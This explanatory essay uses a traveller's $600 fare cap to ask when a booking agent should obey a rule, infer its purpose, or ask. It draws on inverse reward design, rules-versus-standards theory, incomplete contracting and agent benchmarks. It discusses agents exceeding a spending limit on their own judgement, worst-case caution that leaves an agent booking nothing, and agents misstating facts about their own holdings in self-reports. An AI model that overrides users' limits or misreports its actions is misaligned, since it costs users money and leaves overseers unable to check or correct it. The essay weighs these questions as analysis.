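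She can also shorten the prompt by having a payment service and ordinary code handle the $750 limit, the expiry date and the arithmetic. The agent then needs only the entries that call for judgement or conversation. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements, including those left out of the prompt, and testing all of them whenever the model changes.

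## When should an agent follow the rule, look past it, or ask?

Suppose a traveller told her agent to spend less than $600 on a ticket to a conference, but fares have jumped and the cheapest one left costs $680. The agent is fairly sure she would rather pay the extra $80 than miss the event. It could follow the limit and book nothing, buy the ticket because it infers that she didn't mean the limit to apply in this situation, or ask her, which helps only if she answers in time.

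### The case for the letter

The traveller may know something the agent doesn't. If her employer refunds nothing on fares above $600, the ticket would cost her the full $680, and an agent that has never seen the expense policy could be very confident and still wrong. Following the rule also keeps it easy to correct if it's a bad one, because she can see which number ruled out the ticket.

An agent is also harder to sway when it follows a numerical limit than when it interprets the limit's purpose. Once it accepts reasons for going over $600, sellers have an incentive to supply them, such as a warning that only one seat is left.

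Anthropic accepts part of this case, even though it mostly wants its Claude models to use judgement in applying broad principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, it grants that specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour. It objects to relying on rules more widely because models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated, and the $680 week may be one of those.

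### Reading the rule as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to notice such situations. The method treats a written objective as evidence about what its author wants, and assumes that the author chose it with particular situations in mind. For the traveller's agent, it has four steps.

1. The agent lists the purposes she might have had and gives each a starting probability.
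2. For each purpose, it works out how well the written rule would have served her in the situations she had in mind.
3. It raises the probability of the purposes that the rule would have served well, compared with other rules she could have written.
4. In a new situation, it chooses the action whose worst outcome, across the purposes that are still plausible, is the least bad.

The second and third steps use a version of the logit model. The probability that she writes a given rule is proportional to

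e^(β × value of the results the rule leads to in those situations)

where her true purpose determines the value, and β measures how good she is at writing rules.

Suppose she pictured the original four flights, and β is 0.01 per dollar. If an hour were worth $200 to her, the cap would have excluded flight D and left her $370 worse off with flight C. She would then have been about 1/40 as likely to write the cap as to write no cap, so the agent can nearly rule that purpose out. It remains plausible that her employer refuses fares above $600, or that she just guessed no normal fare would be higher. The cap would have made sense in either case, but at $680 the agent should follow it in the first case and look past it in the second.

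The table shows what each action is worth to her compared with no booking, assuming that attending the conference is worth $500 to her and a question costs her $20.

| | Employer refuses fares over $600 | $600 was a guess at a normal fare |
|---|---|---|
| Book at $680 | −$180 | $500 |
| Ask first | −$20 | $480 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

An agent that follows the fourth step does nothing. It doesn't ask, because in the worst case the question wastes $20. If it instead gave the two purposes equal probability and maximised expected value, it would ask, because asking is worth $230 on average and booking is worth $160. By the calculation Horvitz used for LookOut, asking is best when the probability that she was only guessing is between 4% and 89%.

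Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because an agent that only averages over the possible objectives behaves as if the average were the true one, and so ignores its uncertainty. They acknowledge that worst-case planning makes an agent avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline it compares actions with. If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent does nothing unless some action is better under every plausible objective. In their tests, the typical results of the training situations worked best as the baseline.

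Worst-case planning also assumes an extreme dislike of risk, which the traveller may not share. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes agents that act as proxies, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set or limit their attitude to risk. A bold traveller's proxy would book at a lower probability than a cautious traveller's.

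The evidence for inverse reward design comes from small simulated worlds. A robot had to reach a target across dirt and grass, and its designer's objective omitted lava because the training map had none. On new maps that were 5% lava, a robot that took the objective literally often drove through the lava, while a robot that used inverse reward design mostly went around it. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch of ground. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which worsened the literal robot's results. Inference also became harder for the other robot, because it had to find an objective that explained good behaviour on the labelled map and work out how uncertain that objective was. No human designers took part, and the model assumes that designers' errors are independent, whereas people tend to repeat theirs.

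The method also makes an agent cautious about options that a rule allows. A $380 ticket is well under the traveller's cap, but it includes an overnight stop in a country where she might need a visa. If she never pictured such a ticket, the cap is no evidence that she would accept it.

### Can anyone still check the agent?

An agent that may reinterpret its instructions can excuse anything it does. If it books at $680, the traveller can't tell whether it understood her well, made a mistake, or favoured the airline. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* raises a similar objection about much more powerful systems, and argues that if a developer gives a system complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning sign. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks that models have to follow the spirit of their rules for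 the system to work well, but he expects this to cause trouble as they become more capable.

The agent could instead use its reading of the rule's purpose only to add caution. It could question or decline a booking that the rule allows, but it could never exceed the limit without approval. The traveller could still use a receipt to check whether the agent kept to the limit. But she would sometimes miss a conference because nobody could reach her for approval.

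If she lets the agent exceed the limit, she can require it to record the rule, the reason for the exception and the flight it would otherwise have booked. She can review this record, but it may not be accurate. In the month-long trading experiment, agents sometimes cited the right rules but got facts about their own holdings wrong.

Literal obedience leaves a gap too, since a receipt shows that the agent stayed under $600 but not why it chose that flight.

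### How often does the case come up?

Lawmakers face a similar choice between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out its content in advance, while a standard costs more to use, because people have to interpret it before they act and a court has to interpret it again afterwards. A rule only has to be created once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case, so rules are better for situations that come up often and standards are better for rare and varied ones.

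Suppose it would take the traveller half an hour to decide what her agent should do in an airline strike. At $40 an hour, that costs $20, the same as answering one question when a strike happens. If strikes affect one trip in 200 and she takes ten trips a year, she can expect one every 20 years, so she shouldn't bother writing a rule. A company that makes 10,000 bookings a year should write one, because it can expect 50 affected bookings a year, and answering a question about each would cost it $1,000.

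Language models change this comparison because an agent can apply "book at a sensible price" to thousands of flights for very little money. But Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to act in line with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires, whereas the meaning of a standard is decided only after they have acted. The agent would learn what price the traveller considers sensible only after she saw the bill.

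Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A simple rule wrongly blocks some actions and wrongly allows others, but its author can often fix this by adding detail, without leaving the decision to anyone's judgement. For example, the traveller's cap is still a rule in its longer version, which has a goal of $600 and a hard limit of $750.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

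The traveller can't cover everything, however much detail she adds. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract. An ideal contract would specify what should happen in every possible state of the world, but economists and lawyers have long known that nobody can write one. People fail to imagine some events, find others too costly to draft terms for, and leave out facts that a court couldn't verify.

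Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The traveller might refuse to say in June what she would pay for a flight in November. She could then reasonably tell the agent to ask her again when fares appear.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people read them together with implied terms. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but both sides know roughly what would follow from either. Similarly, a worker paid a fixed amount for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase that later appears in the way, even though the contract never mentioned vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

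A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not solve the problem either. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution needs agents that can consult the norms of the people around them.

A current language model was trained on plenty of text about vases and hurricanes, so it can supply many implied terms that a robot in 2018 could not. But shared norms fill a gap only when most people would fill it the same way. Nearly everyone would agree that an agent shouldn't buy a ticket for a cancelled conference, but no norm determines whether a particular traveller would pay $80 more to attend a conference that is still on.

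The contract literature also contains a warning about writing down only what is easy to measure. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, since rewarding scores draws effort away from things like teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, a traveller who gives her agent an exact price target but never mentions rest may get a cheaper and more exhausting trip than one who gives no target. She could put a number on rest too, or tell the agent that she cares about more than the price target.

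### What models and their developers do

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which a person's choices guided an agent slightly better than a written prompt did, also shows what models do when the two conflict. The researchers gave one agent a person's choices, another the person's prompt, and a third both. With Claude Opus 4.5, the first two agents disagreed on 25% of decisions, and in those cases the third followed the prompt 67% of the time. With GPT-5.4, the first two disagreed on 28% of decisions, and the third followed the prompt in 49% of those. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models.

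Siding with the choices was probably more accurate than siding with the prompt. Each decision had only two options, so whenever the first two agents disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Claude was about three percentage points more accurate overall with the choices than with the prompt, which implies that the choices were right in roughly 57% of its conflicts and the prompt in 43%. But the prompts were mostly loose descriptions of taste, so the result doesn't show how often either model would override an explicit rule such as "stay under $600". A traveller who wrote that rule would have more reason to object if a model overrode it.

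An instruction about the current task should usually outrank a habit. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 11 tasks in which the two conflict, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one for a special trip. Agents made the right personal choices less often in these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole, although they carried out the basic actions about as well.

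Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to consider the wording and the purpose of an instruction. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what people want neither too literally nor too liberally. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, a model should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. The Spec also covers agents with incomplete instructions. OpenAI expects these agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

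These principles would probably stop an agent from booking a ticket for a cancelled conference. They don't settle whether it should buy the $680 ticket. Buying it would break the letter of the rule, but whether it would break the spirit depends on why the traveller chose $600.

### Knowing when to ask

If only the traveller knows why she chose the number, the agent has to realise that it can't find the reason in her past bookings. iPrefBench tests this on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a record of 3,051 past events for one fictional user. Its 130 tasks leave out some details that an agent can recover from the record, such as the user's usual restaurant, and others that it can learn only by asking, such as how many people are coming tomorrow.

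The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It made the right choice for 76% of the details it could infer and 51% of those it had to ask about. It asked about only 44% of the details it had no other way of knowing, and the other agents asked about even fewer. In one failure, the user wanted a round trip but hadn't given dates. The agent accepted the dates already filled in on the form and never treated them as something to decide.

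With more history, the agents got better at inferring preferences but no better at noticing missing information. Qwen 3.8-27B asked for 34% of the details only the user knew when it had no history, and 21% when it had the full record. A long purchase history could therefore make a booking agent more confident without helping it recognize that a trip differs from earlier ones.

Agents asked more than twice as often as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable. So an agent would be more likely to contact the traveller if every flight cost $600 or more than if the only flight under $600 took 14 hours. The second case may be worse for her, but the agent can complete the task without noticing a problem.

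Telling agents to look for gaps before starting helped them, but it also led to more unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of necessary details it asked for rose from 26% to 85%. However, it went from asking about one question every four tasks to more than one per task, and fewer than half of its requests were now necessary.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, studied the opposite problem in customer service, where agents with no limit on questions asked 2.84 per session. They limited eight models to between one and three questions and measured how much of the user's attention the questions took. Each question counted as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking.

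| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

Total task scores fell by only 6% to 14%, but this understates the harm from the limits, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The last column shows how much of the improvement from asking questions remained.

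Whether to limit the number of questions also depends on the model. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models that are better at choosing questions should be allowed to ask more of them.

Prompting the agent to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit that software enforces. Under such a limit, checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%, with little loss in the task score. This check matters because it was pointless questions that people found tiring. When two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgements followed how worthwhile the questions were and had little to do with the questions' length.

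Both studies used simulated users who answered only what an agent asked. Real travellers may volunteer more, which would make questions less valuable. They may also ignore the agent's questions.

### Preferences that change during the search

Asking at the start can't uncover a preference the user hasn't formed yet. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel tasks in which some preferences are impossible to satisfy and others form only when the user learns something new. In one task, a traveller wants to upgrade to business class for under $150. She would pay $200, but says so only after the agent reports that $150 is impossible.

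Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models from 2025 or earlier, met all the user's preferences in 21% of the travel tasks. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on ordinary preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, but 0.61 on impossible ones and 0.65 on ones triggered by new information. In the shopping tasks, it scored only 0.23 on triggered preferences.

Requiring the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't help much. Claude's overall travel score rose from 0.810 to 0.816, while Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it finished only 23% of the travel tasks, down from 96%. Newer models may handle the extra step better.

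The traveller's cap may be a preference of this kind. She might insist on $600 if her agent asks before searching, but drop the limit when she hears that the cheapest flight is $680. The agent should therefore search first and ask about real flights: "The cheapest flight is $680. Should I book it, or is $600 a firm limit?"

### A combined procedure

The traveller can have her agent obey some numbers without exception, use others in its calculations, and rely on its own judgement only where she has written nothing. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but the whole appears to be untested.

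| Part | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Payment software rejects any fare over $750 | Enforced limits worked for coding agents' token budgets, but left more tasks unfinished |
| Stated rate | Ordinary code adds $40 for each hour of travel | The arithmetic is reliable; whether a language model would apply the rate by itself is untested |
| Inference | The agent estimates unstated costs, such as a dawn departure, from past bookings | On iPrefBench, the best agent got 76% of inferable details right |
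| Check for unfamiliar situations | The agent considers whether she had a case like this in mind | Tested only in small simulated worlds |
| Question | The agent asks if the answer could improve the booking by more than her attention is worth | Limits on questions worked with simulated customers; this dollar test is untried |
| No reply | The agent books the best flight within the written limits, or waits if there is none | Untested |

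The dollar test for questions needs particular care. Zhang and colleagues tried a related method, in which the agent weighed a question's estimated information gain against the burden of asking it. The method didn't reduce the amount of attention used, and the agents gained less from each unit of attention. Calculating the gain from fares and stated rates might work better than having a model estimate how useful a question is.

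Of the original four flights, Flight B leaves at 5:50 in the morning and the others leave later. Under the longer version of the rule, D beats B by $10 on the stated numbers alone, which doesn't justify a $20 question. But if her past bookings suggest that she would pay between $20 and $60 to avoid a dawn departure, with every figure in that range equally likely, B's total rises from $830 to between $850 and $890. That averages $870, so Flight A, at $860, becomes the best choice within the $600 goal.

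The agent shouldn't ask her exactly how much she dislikes early flights. A is the wrong choice only if the figure is below $30, and even then she loses at most $10, so the answer would be worth $1.25 on average.

Flight D comes to $820 under the rule, $40 better than A, but its fare is $620 and it needs her manager's approval. Asking her costs $20, so it is worthwhile if her manager is more than 50% likely to agree. The agent sends her one message naming both flights and books A if she hasn't replied within two hours.
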